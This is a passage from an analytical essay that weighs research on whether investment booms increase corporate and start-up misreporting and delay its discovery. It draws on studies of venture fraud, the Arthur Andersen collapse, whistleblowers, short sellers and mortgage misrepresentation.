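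The researchers predicted start-up valuations in each sector and year from the amount that buyout funds, which buy established companies, had raised for that sector over the previous three years. Pension funds and other large investors tend to allocate money to private equity as a whole, so when buyout funds raise more, venture funds usually do too. With more money available for the same start-ups, valuations rise. The researchers then tested whether start-ups first funded when predicted valuations were high faced more fraud allegations.

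This isolates the effect of hot markets only if buyout fundraising affects start-up fraud through the venture market alone. That is plausible, since a pension fund's decision about buyouts seems to have little to do with a founder's decision to lie. But founders in a sector popular with buyout funds may also have more chances to sell their companies at a high price, which gives them a reason to exaggerate whatever the state of the venture market. Such a sector may also attract more attention from regulators and lawyers. The data cannot rule out either possibility.

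The larger estimates should therefore carry less weight than their size suggests. They are about five times the direct estimates, and their ranges are so wide that the true effect could be close to 27%. There is also less evidence than the number of start-ups suggests, because market conditions vary only by sector and year. With seven sectors and 22 years, there are at most 154 distinct measurements of how hot the market was.

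The direct estimate was similar, at 24%, in a November 2025 draft that used 550 cases and left out dismissed suits, so weak lawsuits do not seem to drive it. A harder problem is that the outcome is an allegation, and a start-up that grows quickly after a generous first round becomes a more attractive target for a lawsuit. The adjustments in the table account only for the start-up's position at that round, not for its later growth.

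### How a hot market weakens later monitoring

The start-up evidence suggests a slower mechanism than the one Povel and colleagues model, in which an investor decides once, before funding a firm, whether to check it. A venture capitalist competing for a popular start-up may also have to accept terms that make the founders harder to monitor for years. Dyck, Fang and colleagues found that start-ups first funded in hot markets had more founder-friendly contracts and more investors over the following five years.

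Start-ups whose founders control the board were 88% more likely to begin a fraud in a given year than those where investors control it or share control. Each additional investor was associated with an 8.4% increase in that likelihood, perhaps because investors with small stakes rely on one another to check the company. Founders' age, education and gender made much less difference. The researchers tried to keep differences in detection from skewing the results by predicting when a fraud began rather than when it came to light, and by adjusting for the start-up's size and visibility.

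The result for founder control also holds across different years at the same start-up, so it does not simply reflect some founders being more honest than others. But it is still a correlation, because a founder who plans to deceive investors has a reason to demand control first, and investors may give up control when a company is doing so well that it has more to gain from continuing to look successful.

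The 88% figure is also less reliable than it looks. Board information was missing for nearly three quarters of the company-years. When the researchers excluded class actions, which mostly concern companies that have gone public, the increase fell to about 47% and was significant only at the 10% level. Founder control probably matters, but the size of its effect in start-ups that stay private is uncertain.

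If this mechanism is real, the extra fraud caused by a boom can occur after the boom ends. A start-up that gave its founders control in a boom year still has the same board when money becomes scarce and its results disappoint. Comparing fraud in boom years with fraud in other years would then miss some of the boom's effect.

### Founders who raise money again

Fear of never raising money again might deter founders from lying even when investors are not watching. Dyck, Fang and colleagues looked for this penalty by matching each founder accused of fraud with one who had not been accused. The founders in each pair had the same sector, gender, number of previous start-ups and time at their current company. Either both or neither had attended a leading university, and they were as close in age as possible.

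Over the six years after the first charge, the accused founders started on average 0.017 more venture-backed companies than the founders they were matched with. The difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a large drop. Few of the accused founders went to prison, so most were free to start another company.

This suggests that the venture market does little to punish fraud, although the study did not test whether accused founders had to accept worse terms. The finding fits Celentano and colleagues' estimate that the penalties for misreporting at public companies are small. It does not show that punishment is weaker in booms, because the comparison does not separate boom years from slow ones. It is relevant because a lack of monitoring can make a difference only if the penalties for fraud are small enough that managers are tempted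 to commit it.

### A rising trend that is hard to interpret

Fraud among start-ups has also become more common. Among those that had raised at least $10 million, the share engaged in a fraud that later came to light rose from 0.11% in 2003 to 0.67% in 2021. Over the same period, the rate fell among companies owned by private equity funds and was flat or falling among public companies. Stricter enforcement across the economy would probably have raised all three rates.

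This rise is hard to credit to the long boom in venture capital because the dates are unreliable. The researchers did not know when the misconduct in class actions began, so they dated it to the year the company went public. Class actions make up a third of the cases, and 2021 had more new listings than any other year in the study, so some of that year's spike in new frauds reflects the number of listings.

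Dyck, Fang and colleagues also compared newly public companies with and without venture backing. Investors, regulators and lawyers watch all such companies closely, so differences in detection should be small. After adjustment for size and growth, the venture-backed companies were 4.4 percentage points more likely to face a class action over conduct within two years of listing, a gap equal to 54% of the average rate.

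This gap was 4.5 points in 2002 to 2012 and 4.3 points in 2013 to 2023. Only the later figure is statistically significant, but its sample is more than twice as large. The researchers' own estimates therefore do not support their view that the gap comes mainly from the later period, when founders had more power. The comparison is good evidence that venture-backed companies face more fraud suits, but not that the problem grew as the market became hotter.

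National figures on valuations do not help much either. Start-up valuations and fraud both rose sharply after the 2008 financial crisis, but the paper describes valuations as following fraud by two or three years. This may be a wording error. If not, valuations rose too late to have caused the rise in fraud.

### Companies that face inspection before they list

One study seems to point the other way. In *The Quality of Financial Reporting Around Initial Public Offerings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Youngki Jang and Jung Eun Park examined 1,922 American companies that went public between 2002 and 2023. They identified 156 that restated (published corrected versions of) their pre-listing accounts, 41 while regulators were still reviewing the offering and 115 after the shares had begun trading. The newly listed companies were less likely than comparable established companies to announce a restatement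 after the offering.

This is surprising if companies misreport because they need money, since few companies want investors' money more than those about to list. Earlier researchers had suspected widespread manipulation at this stage because companies' reported profits exceeded their cash flow by unusually large amounts. Jang and Park argue that such gaps are often normal at young, fast-growing companies, and that inspection by auditors, underwriters, lawyers and the regulator improves the accounts. Selection may also contribute, since companies whose accounts would not pass inspection may decide not to list.

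The finding is consistent with the evidence on booms. Jang and Park compare new issuers with established companies, and report no comparison between hot and cold markets. Misreporting by new issuers could be rare on average and still increase when investors are optimistic, and Wang, Winton and Yu studied whether it does. The two studies also measure different things. Restatements include innocent errors and exclude misleading omissions that break no accounting rule, such as the one at Sotheby's.

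Jang and Park's work challenges the idea that optimism and a need for money are enough to produce widespread misreporting. People who had to inspect the accounts before investors could buy seem to have limited misreporting, even in a period that included the very hot market of 2021.

However, companies that later restated their accounts had paid higher fees to their auditors and underwriters, and had sold their shares at a deeper discount to the first day's trading price. Jang and Park infer that all these parties partly recognised the risk before anyone announced a misstatement. If so, some auditors and underwriters charged more to work with doubtful companies but still let the offerings proceed. Investors who relied on the published accounts would have learned little from knowing they had passed review.

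### How well the evidence supports the first premise

The first premise, that companies commit more misreporting in booms, is probably true. Studies of newly listed companies, established companies and start-ups all find more alleged or exposed misreporting when investors are more optimistic, and they measure optimism in different ways. Honest errors show no such pattern, so detection is unlikely to explain all of it. The studies are not fully independent, though, because two cover the dot-com boom, all concern American companies, and all infer hidden misreporting from cases that came to light.

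The evidence does not settle whether misreporting falls at the very top of a boom, so it would be unwise to treat an extreme boom as safe. The two studies of public companies found that misreporting falls when optimism about an industry is extreme, which favours Povel and colleagues over Kedia and Philippon. But the decline depends on a small number of extreme cases, and it barely applies among individual companies. *Venture Fraud* could not have found a decline because it tested only whether more heat goes with more fraud overall.

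The effect is also smaller than the biggest scandals suggest. When optimism is one standard deviation higher, public companies have roughly a fifth more exposed misstatement and start-ups face a quarter more allegations. Optimism in a major boom may be two or three standard deviations above normal, but if misreporting rises and then falls as optimism grows, the effect does not increase proportionally. The capital-flow estimates are consistent with a much larger effect but do not establish one.

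Suppose one company in ten misreports in ordinary times. An increase of a quarter during a boom would raise that to one in eight. This would give someone willing to rely on company reports before the boom little reason to stop, unless the boom also made false reports harder to discover.

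## Whether booms delay discovery

The other half of the first premise is that booms delay the discovery of misreporting. This is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that booms increase misreporting. Researchers have good evidence that most fraud stays hidden and that sudden scrutiny exposes much of it, but little evidence that fraud stays hidden longer in a boom than in ordinary years.

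### The bezzle

In *The Great Crash, 1929*, published in 1955, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called the stock of undiscovered embezzlement the "bezzle". Months or years can pass between a theft and its discovery, and meanwhile the thief has the money and the victim does not feel poorer. Galbraith argued that people are trusting in good times, so embezzlers steal more and their victims discover less. In a depression, people assume the worst of anyone who handles money, audits become thorough, and the bezzle shrinks.

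The passage is an observation about human behaviour, not a measurement. It also combines two effects that are hard to separate, because the size of the bezzle depends on both how much fraud begins and how long it stays hidden. If 100 frauds begin each year and each stays hidden for two years, 200 are hidden at any time. That number rises to 250 if 125 frauds begin each year, or if each stays hidden for two and a half years. So even if someone could count the bezzle, its growth would not prove that discovery had slowed.

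A reviewer in The Spectator (1955) added that in good times an embezzler may be able to repay the money before anyone checks. A company that inflates its profits can similarly hope that its real profits will catch up with the reported ones. Frauds that end this way never appear in a count of scandals, so a boom could hide some misreporting permanently.

### What Arthur Andersen's collapse revealed

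To estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden, researchers need a group of companies that outsiders suddenly began to examine closely. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen provided one. Andersen audited Enron and about a fifth of all large listed American companies. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion. Journalists and short sellers searched them for similar fraud, and they had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons not to miss anything.

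Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets of more than $750 million. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Because this misconduct had already begun, the extra scrutiny could not have deterred it.

The commission rate equals the share of companies caught divided by the detection likelihood:

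Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) / Pr(caught given fraud)

Researchers can count the companies caught, but they cannot observe the detection likelihood. Dyck and colleagues estimate it by making two assumptions: that Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies, and that the scrutiny after Enron exposed every fraud among them. The share of Andersen's clients caught then equals the commission rate for all companies, so:

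Detection likelihood = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught

For example, if outsiders exposed fraud at 2% of other companies and 6% of former Andersen clients, the likelihood of detection would be one third. The actual estimates vary with the type of misconduct.

| Type of misconduct | Cases | Detection likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors helped expose | 21 | 0.29 |
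| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 63 | 0.47 |
| Enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission | 59 | 0.52 |

The researchers' best estimate is 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). It combines the first two rows because a new auditor is likely to notice false accounts but not, say, a secret price-fixing agreement.

In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that led to a lawsuit. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated likelihood of detection, gives the study's main result, that about 10% of large companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with an interval of 7% to 14%. This figure is less certain than the interval suggests, because the 3.4% comes from lawsuits while the 0.33 comes mostly from corrected accounts, which need not involve fraud. Using the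 detection likelihood for lawsuits alone, 0.47, would give 7%. The researchers think 0.47 is too high because new auditors would have missed many of the omissions that lead to lawsuits. Their argument is reasonable but hard to check.

If 10% of companies commit fraud and a third of them are eventually exposed, then 7% of the companies with clean records have committed fraud. If a boom halved the chance of exposure, that share would be 8.5%.

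### Whether Andersen's clients were ordinary companies

The estimate would be wrong if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups for 1998 to 2000 on eight measures, including two scores that predict manipulation from a company's accounts. Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them. They corrected their accounts a little more often (16.4%, against 13.7% of other companies), but that could be chance. If the difference was real, the estimate from corrected accounts would rise from 0.34 to about 0.40, and most misreporting would still be hidden.

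The researchers repeated the comparison for discoveries made between 2004 and 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, and found no significant difference between the groups. This suggests that Andersen's clients were ordinary companies. It also suggests that the scrutiny exposed misconduct that would otherwise have stayed hidden, since merely bringing discoveries forward would have left fewer for later years.

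The mix of industries is a bigger concern, because Andersen had an unusually large number of clients in communications and transport. When the researchers excluded that sector, the estimate based on fraud that auditors helped expose doubled to 0.59 and no longer differed significantly from complete detection. The estimate based on corrected accounts barely changed.

The estimate assumes that scrutiny exposed every fraud, which is surely false, so it overstates the likelihood of detection. If new auditors and journalists found only 80% of the fraud at Andersen's clients, the true detection likelihood elsewhere would be 0.27. Other methods also suggest that less than a third of misreporting comes to light. Dyck and colleagues cite an estimate by Zakolyukina (2018) that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts, with a detection likelihood of 0.06. Celentano and colleagues estimate a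 2.1% annual chance of detection, at which a company would have to misreport for about 19 years to face a one-in-three chance of being caught. Both estimates probably include milder exaggeration, which is harder to detect.

None of these figures shows that booms delay discovery. The "normal times" in the Andersen study are 2002 and 2003, when investors had just lost a lot of money and the Enron and WorldCom scandals were in the news. The study has no measurement from the late 1990s, when detection may well have been less likely.

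### Why a wave of scandals after a crash proves little

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 companies misreport in ordinary years, and a third of these cases are discovered. Suppose also that the number of discovered cases doubles after a boom ends. The table shows three possible explanations.

| Explanation | Companies that misreport | Share exposed | Scandals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary years, for comparison | 100 | 33% | 33 |
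| Twice as much misreporting | 200 | 33% | 67 |
| Twice the chance of exposure | 100 | 67% | 67 |
| A quarter more misreporting and closer scrutiny | 125 | 53% | 67 |

The number of scandals alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. In the last row, misreporting rises by about as much as the studies of public companies and start-ups found in moderately hot markets. Closer scrutiny would then account for most of the rise in scandals.

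A wave of fraud discoveries after a crash would not show that the boom had delayed discovery. A crash can make exposure more likely than usual even if the boom never made it less likely. Or the boom may have produced more fraud, which then came to light after the usual delay.

The same problem affects the peak in exposed fraud around 2000. Dyck and colleagues apply their detection likelihood of one third to every period, which implies that 8.7% of large companies were committing securities fraud in 1998 and 1999, and 14.6% in 2000 and 2001. But the scrutiny after Enron may have come too late to expose many of the older frauds. If only 20% of the frauds of 1998 and 1999 were ever exposed, about the same share of large companies committed fraud in both periods.

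Discoveries can also surge without a crash. Until Lie published research in 2005, outsiders did not understand that companies were backdating executives' share options, which means recording an award as if it had been made on an earlier day when the share price was low. Black, Nilsson and colleagues (2018) report in *Information Production, Misconduct Effort, and the Duration of Financial Misrepresentation* that the Securities and Exchange Commission uncovered several long-running cases once the practice became widely known. The American economy was growing at the time. The scrutiny after Enron had not exposed backdating, presumably because nobody knew to look for it. A new kind of misreporting may therefore stay hidden in downturns as well as booms.

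### Who finds fraud

Optimism gives only some people less reason to look for fraud, so its effect on discovery depends on who usually finds fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to find who set off the scandal. This was often not the person the press had credited. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually described as the whistleblower.

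In about a third of the cases, the company itself revealed the fraud, usually after a change of management or during a financial crisis. Companies that can easily raise money have fewer crises, which is one of the better reasons to expect booms to delay discovery.

Outsiders and individual employees exposed the other 152 cases. Employees exposed 17% of them, short sellers 14.5%, financial analysts 13.5%, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10.5%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Shareholders exposed only 3%. In Povel and colleagues' model, booms lead investors to check less, but these figures suggest that most discoveries do not depend directly on shareholders' checks.

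Employees and industry regulators often come across evidence of fraud in their normal work, so they do not have to decide whether it is worth searching for. Their knowledge should not depend much on the state of the market, although an employee who owns share options has more to lose by speaking up when prices are high.

Rewards also encourage employees to expose fraud. In American healthcare, where a person who reports fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Such rewards do not shrink when investors become optimistic, which is relevant to how governments might encourage and protect insiders at AI companies.

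Auditors have weaker incentives. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client around the same time, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds were exposed in another way. Even so, auditors' share of discoveries rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, and the Securities and Exchange Commission's share rose from 5% to 10%. Dyck and colleagues attribute the auditors' increase to a stricter auditing standard introduced in October 2002, though general alarm may also have contributed. These shares do not measure how long the exposed frauds had lasted, but they suggest that some of the people who find fraud look harder after a scandal.

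### Short sellers in a rising market

Short sellers can profit from finding fraud, and they seem to be good at it. Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, found that bets against misreporting companies rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, especially when it was severe. Companies that attracted more short selling were also exposed sooner. But short sellers may choose companies whose frauds are already close to collapse, so this does not prove that they caused the faster discovery.

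A boom makes short sellers' work riskier. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. If the price rises in the meantime, the short seller can lose a lot of money despite being right about the fraud. Short sellers can also face threats of violence, as happened after investors drove up the price of the video-game retailer GameStop in early 2021, according to *Short campaigns by hedge funds* (2026).

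CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns* describes indirect evidence that these risks matter, from research on short sellers who publicly accuse companies of fraud. Heavy short selling before an accusation was more strongly related to the later change in the share price when prices had been rising or shares were expensive to borrow. One explanation is that short sellers make large bets in these conditions only when their evidence is strong. If so, they probably pass over weaker cases in a boom, including some real frauds. Short sellers also have no easy way to bet against companies whose shares do not trade publicly, so they do little to expose fraud at start-ups in any conditions.

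### How long fraud lasts

Black and colleagues come closest to testing directly whether booms prolong fraud. They studied 191 cases of misreporting that began between 1982 and 2006 and led to enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The misreporting lasted 7.5 quarters on average and nearly eight years in the longest case. The researchers estimated the chance that misreporting still under way in a given quarter would stop in that quarter.

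For a typical company in its sixth quarter of misreporting, the chance of stopping was 11.7% in a quarter without an annual audit, 17.2% in a quarter with one, and 38.4% if the auditor also added explanatory remarks to the report. These remarks often concern routine matters such as a change in accounting standards, but they seem to alert other people. Companies may anticipate the audit, since 57% of the frauds began in the first quarter of the financial year, which leaves the most time to prepare.

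The chance of stopping was 12.3% at companies that at least one financial analyst followed and 6.6% at the others. But when a company gained an analyst, the chance fell from 13.7% to 11.0%, perhaps because other people took the new coverage as a sign of quality. An industry that attracts many new analysts in a boom might therefore look safer than it is. This evidence is weak, because the effect of new analysts was no longer significant once the researchers also accounted for analysts who had left.

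The researchers included the stock market's return in each quarter because Povel and colleagues predict less monitoring in good times. The return had no significant effect on how long misreporting lasted. The researchers also found no significant differences between the five-year periods they compared.

This is some evidence against delay, but the test fits the claim poorly. One quarter's return is a weak measure of whether investors have been optimistic for years, and the period from 1997 to 2001 combines the dot-com boom with the start of the crash. The study also measures when a company stopped publishing false accounts, not when anyone found out, so a fraud that stopped in 2000 and was exposed in 2003 is counted as ending in 2000.

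A company's own share performance did correlate with whether its misreporting stopped. In the sixth quarter, misreporting was 3.5 percentage points less likely to stop at a company whose shares had beaten the market by 16% that quarter than at one whose shares had trailed it by 18%. People may ask fewer questions of a successful company, as the theory of delay predicts. But the cause could run the other way, because the returns come from the same quarter as the outcome, and a share price falls when investors begin to suspect fraud.

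There are few other direct tests of how quickly fraud comes to light at different points in the market cycle, and a good one would be difficult. Suppose a crash in 2001 exposes every fraud then in progress. Frauds that began in 1996 will have lasted five years and those that began in 2000 only one, so discovery will appear fastest for frauds that began at the top of the boom. A fair test would estimate, for each year, the chance that a fraud already in progress comes to light, and would have to allow for frauds that never do.

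### How enforcement can create waves of fraud

The way regulators work could also cause waves of fraud. *Everlasting Fraud* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) models a regulator that divides its effort among several companies. The more false information a company has published, the more investors gain from its exposure, so the regulator concentrates on the worst offender. The others can then exaggerate more safely until they catch up. Once the regulator exposes the worst offender, it moves on to the next, and the exposed company eventually starts exaggerating again. In the model, fraud never disappears, and its levels at different companies tend to rise together.

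The model can produce a wave without a boom. Fang and colleagues cite Hail, Tahoun and Wang's (2018) history of corporate scandals from 1800 to 2015, in which new regulation tends to follow scandals but also to precede them. Fang and colleagues argue that theories based on companies' growth prospects, including that of Povel and colleagues, cannot explain why waves occur in busts as well as booms. This objection is weaker if the waves consist of exposed frauds, because a fraud exposed in a bust may have begun in the boom.

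Fang and colleagues also fitted their model to American data from 1999 to 2017. Companies that investors were least uncertain about had a 0.7% chance of detection per quarter, compared with 0.9% for the rest. That difference is small for a theory in which regulators concentrate on the worst cases. But the model fits the data reasonably well, so it may still explain why fraud clusters even when investors' optimism has not changed.

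In another theory, a long absence of audits encourages fraud. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models a company that does not know whether its inspector can audit regularly. Each period without an audit makes the company more confident that the inspector lacks the capacity.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a constrained inspector audits in 5% of periods and a capable one in 40%, and that the company initially sees a 20% chance that its inspector is constrained. It therefore puts the chance of an audit in the first period at 33%. After five periods without an audit, it lowers that figure to 15%, and after ten, to 6%. At some point, cheating becomes worthwhile. A capable inspector may be trying as hard as possible throughout, but the company sees only that no audits have taken place.

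Lukyanov's model has no business cycle, and the number of missed audits needed to guarantee cheating can be very large if the company cares enough about its future. But if people check less in a boom, companies could learn from the lack of checks that they are unlikely to be caught. Slower detection would then lead to more misreporting, and the two halves of the first premise would reinforce each other. In the model, even an audit that finds nothing interrupts this process, because the company learns from it that the inspector can still act.

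## The mortgage boom as a test of unused checks

Hidden misreporting can be measured more directly in the American mortgage boom of the mid-2000s than in the studies of companies, because other people had also recorded many of the facts that banks disclosed to investors. Economists later compared the two sets of records and found false statements whether or not anyone had noticed them at the time. The boom also challenges the idea that reports stay honest merely because someone could check them.

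Banks bought home loans, pooled thousands of them, and sold investors securities that paid out as the borrowers repaid. By 2007, investors held about $2 trillion of these securities that had no government guarantee. They received data on each loan, including whether the borrower lived in the home and whether it also secured a second mortgage. People are more likely to default on a home if they don't live in it or if they owe more against it. To test such data, researchers need a second record of the same facts, one that the reporter does not control.

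### What the second records showed

*Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, 2013) compared the data given to investors on about 1.9 million loans from 2005 to 2007 with the borrowers' files at the credit bureau Equifax. Investors could not see those files when they bought. Of the loans reported to have no second mortgage, 7.1% had one that began within 45 days of the first, or 13.6% counting home-equity credit lines. Of the borrowers reported as living in the home, 6.4% never had a mailing address in its zip code during the loan's first year. In total, 9.1% of loans had at least one of these problems, or 12.2% counting credit lines.

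Loans with a hidden second mortgage were about 10 percentage points more likely to fall 90 days behind within two years than similar loans without one, an increase of about 70%. Loans with a disclosed second mortgage defaulted about as often as those with a hidden one, so the extra debt made the loans riskier, and the false statement hid that risk from investors.

A faulty match between the databases could have created false discrepancies, so the researchers also examined the internal records of New Century, a large lender to riskier borrowers. Of its loans that seemed to have a hidden second mortgage, 93% had one in New Century's own files, so the lender knew about those mortgages and the information was lost somewhere between it and the investors. The false information about occupancy was also in New Century's files, so it seems to have originated earlier, with borrowers or brokers.

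*Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?* (Griffin and Maturana, 2016) found at least one sign of misrepresentation on about 48% of loans. The sample was 3.1 million loans from 2002 to 2007, according to a CFA Institute summary of the same title by Strauss (2016). The table compares the two studies. Each share is a percentage of the loans on which the researchers could test that statement.

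| Statement to investors | Second record | Share misreported | Increase in default |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second mortgage | Credit-bureau files (Piskorski and colleagues) | 7.1% | About 70% |
| No second mortgage | County property records (Griffin and Maturana) | 13.4% | 97% |
| Borrower lives in the home | Mailing address in credit-bureau files (Piskorski and colleagues) | 6.4% | Over 60% |
| Borrower lives in the home | Mailing address for tax records (Griffin and Maturana) | 7.7% | 8% |
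| Appraised value of the home | Automated estimate of its value (Griffin and Maturana) | 44.9% | 34% |

Most of the gap between 9% and 48% comes from appraisals, which Piskorski and colleagues did not examine. Hidden second mortgages and false occupancy could affect at most about 21% of Griffin and Maturana's loans, even if no loan had both problems. Both teams checked for these two problems and found broadly similar amounts of misreporting in different records, so errors in one database are unlikely to explain the results. They disagree about how much false occupancy raised the risk of default. Their different periods do not explain this, because Piskorski and colleagues found an increase of 56% even among loans made in 2005.

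The appraisal figure needs more caution. An appraisal is an opinion and the automated value is an estimate, so the two can differ without anyone lying. Griffin and Maturana generally treated an appraisal as overstated if it was more than 5% above the automated value, but used 20% in their detailed analysis of defaults. Suppose, for illustration, that every appraisal is honest and that the gaps follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10%. About 31% of appraisals would be at least 5% too high, but only about 2% would be at least 20% too high. The figure of 48% is therefore not an estimate of how many loans involved a lie.

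Many appraisers seem to have inflated their values. Griffin (2020) reports in *Ten Years of Evidence*, a review of the research, that upward bias was much larger where the loan came to a round percentage of the home's value, such as 80%, and that defaults jumped at the same points. Honest errors would not cluster at round percentages. Griffin owns a company that is suing banks over mortgage fraud, a financial interest disclosed in the review.

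### Whether investors already knew

In *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), a post on the Atlanta Fed's Real Estate Research blog, three economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Boston and Atlanta argued that the deception had little or no effect on investors' decisions. They reasoned that sensible buyers assume some unverifiable claims are false and pay less for everything as a result. Investors also based their forecasts on how earlier loans had performed. If a steady share of "owner-occupied" loans had always gone to people who lived elsewhere, the past default rate for that label already included those loans, so only an increase in misreporting would have misled investors.

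Their main evidence was a forecast that analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers published in August 2005. The analysts expected pools of subprime loans (loans to people with poor credit histories) to lose about 17% if house prices fell by 5% a year for three years. Prices fell twice as fast, and the pools lost about 23%. Investors seem to have understood what a fall in prices would do but thought it was unlikely to happen.

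The economists also calculated how far misreporting could have misled a completely naive investor. If 15% of loans were misreported and these were 1.6 times as likely to default, total defaults would be 1.09 times the forecast:

(0.85 × 1) + (0.15 × 1.6) = 1.09

A forecast of 8% would then become 8.7%. Actual defaults on subprime loans made in 2006 exceeded expectations by about 40 percentage points.

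The objection is right that misreporting did not directly cause most of the losses, even on Griffin and Maturana's much broader measure. If 48% of loans were misreported and these were 1.51 times as likely to default, a forecast of 8% would rise to about 10%, and that increase explains only 2 of the 40 points.

The claim that investors had already allowed for misreporting is weaker. Investors could know that some loans were misreported without knowing which ones. Piskorski and colleagues examined 353 pools and found that investors demanded about 0.31 percentage points more yield when borrowers' disclosed debts were higher by 10% of their homes' value. A typical increase in false occupancy raised the yield by only about 0.04 points, and hidden second mortgages had no significant effect. Investors thus responded to disclosed risks but barely to hidden ones, so sellers gained little by being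 honest. The researchers estimated yields from the securities' interest rates because they could not see the prices that investors paid.

The two sides also disagree about whether misreporting increased. Piskorski and colleagues found that hidden second mortgages peaked in early 2006 and false occupancy in early 2007, and took this as support for Povel and colleagues' model. The Federal Reserve economists replied that the changes were minimal and sometimes in the wrong direction. The data begin in 2005, when the boom was well under way, so they cannot show how much misreporting was normal. The regional pattern is also mixed, since false occupancy was most common where prices had soared, as in Florida, but hidden second mortgages were more common where prices had risen less, as in Texas. The mortgage studies therefore add little to the evidence that booms increase misreporting.

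Griffin replies more broadly that fraudulent lending helped to inflate house prices and so contributed to the crash. Prices rose 61% from 2003 to 2006 and then fell 33% in areas where the lenders with the most hidden second mortgages had a large market share, compared with a 26% rise and a 5% fall where their share was small. Griffin acknowledges that this does not prove causation, and that the same lenders may have done as much damage through reckless lending without fraud.

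Misreporting can be worth catching even if it accounts for only a small part of the losses. If 9.1% of the loans in a $1 billion pool are misreported, those loans have a default rate 10 percentage points higher, and each default loses half the loan, then investors lose about $4.5 million more than the disclosures imply.

### The dispute over borrowers' incomes

Borrowers have a reason to exaggerate their income to a lender but not to the tax authorities. *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications during the Credit Expansion* (Mian and Sufi, 2015) therefore compares income growth on home-purchase applications with income growth on tax returns in the same zip codes. In Englewood and Garfield Park, two poor neighbourhoods of Chicago, incomes grew by 7.7% a year on applications and 1.9% a year on tax returns from 2002 to 2005.

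Between 1991 and 2007, the two measures usually rose together. The relationship disappeared only from 2002 to 2005, and only in areas with many nonconforming loans, which did not meet the standards of the government-sponsored buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. This evidence is less direct than a comparison of individual loans, because the applications cover only home buyers, while the tax returns cover everyone in the area.

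Adelino, Schoar and Severino (2016), in *Loan originations and defaults in the mortgage crisis*, give a different account of the boom. They found that lending grew at all income levels and middle- and high-income borrowers made up a sharply rising share of defaults. In their view, demand from home buyers drove the boom, and the gap between incomes on applications and tax returns arose because people with higher incomes were buying homes in poorer areas.

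Mian and Sufi set out and answer three of their arguments against fraud as the explanation:

- **The fraud was too small.** Other researchers estimated that borrowers with little documentation overstated their incomes by 20% to 25%, but home buyers' reported incomes were at least 75% above the local average. Mian and Sufi reply that buyers always earn more than their neighbours, so fraud has to explain only the increase in the gap.
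- **The pattern also appears where fraud was rare.** Incomes on applications and mortgage lending rose together even in areas dominated by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Mian and Sufi reply that real income growth would produce the same pattern there. If so, this test cannot settle the question for either side.
- **Incomes on applications predict an area's later income.** Mian and Sufi reply that this shows only that richer areas stay richer. Areas where the gap was widest had slower income growth afterwards, and their poverty and unemployment rose.

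The argument about size still has some force. In the poorest areas, buyers' reported incomes rose from at most twice the local average before the boom to at least 2.5 times in 2005, an increase of at least a quarter. If 40% of borrowers overstated their incomes by 25%, the average would rise by only 10%. Mian and Sufi answer that the published estimates are too low because they assume that borrowers with full documentation were honest. They also cite a legal complaint against the lender Countrywide, which describes a review of 100 loans made on borrowers' word about their income. The reviewers compared the stated incomes with tax documents and found almost 60% inflated by more than half, though nothing shows that these loans were typical.

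The strongest evidence for overstatement comes from a census survey that Mian and Sufi added in a later version. In the survey, the real incomes of recent home buyers with mortgages fell slightly during the early 2000s, while the real incomes reported on mortgage applications rose 3.7% a year. Both figures describe home buyers, so an influx of richer buyers cannot explain the difference. Overstatement was therefore probably widespread, though Chicago Booth Review (2015) notes that Mian and Sufi cannot tell whether borrowers or brokers were responsible. Adelino and colleagues could still be right that demand from middle-class buyers mattered more to the boom as a whole.

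### Checks that did not protect investors

The mortgage studies show that a second record can expose a false statement with little effort. Once Equifax had linked its files to the loan data, researchers could test more than a million loans without visiting a house or questioning a borrower. The method works better for definite facts, such as whether a second mortgage exists, than for matters of judgement, such as what a house is worth.

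But a second record doesn't help if nobody has to consult it, or if the people who do consult it keep the results to themselves. The banks that assembled the pools paid outside firms to check the loans. Those firms typically reviewed only 3% to 10% of a pool, Strauss reports, and 28% of the loans in one sample failed to meet the guidelines. Suppose a firm reviews 50 loans out of 1,000 and finds that 14 fail, and the bank removes all 14. If the sample is typical, 266 bad loans remain, or 27% of the remaining pool.

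According to Griffin, the banks put many of the loans that failed the checks into the pools anyway, seem to have used the findings to negotiate lower prices from lenders, and did not share the findings with investors. The credit-rating agencies, which the issuers paid, fed the false loan data into their models. Reputation did not prevent misreporting either. Piskorski and colleagues found a significant amount at every major bank they studied, and at Lehman Brothers it affected more than one loan in seven.

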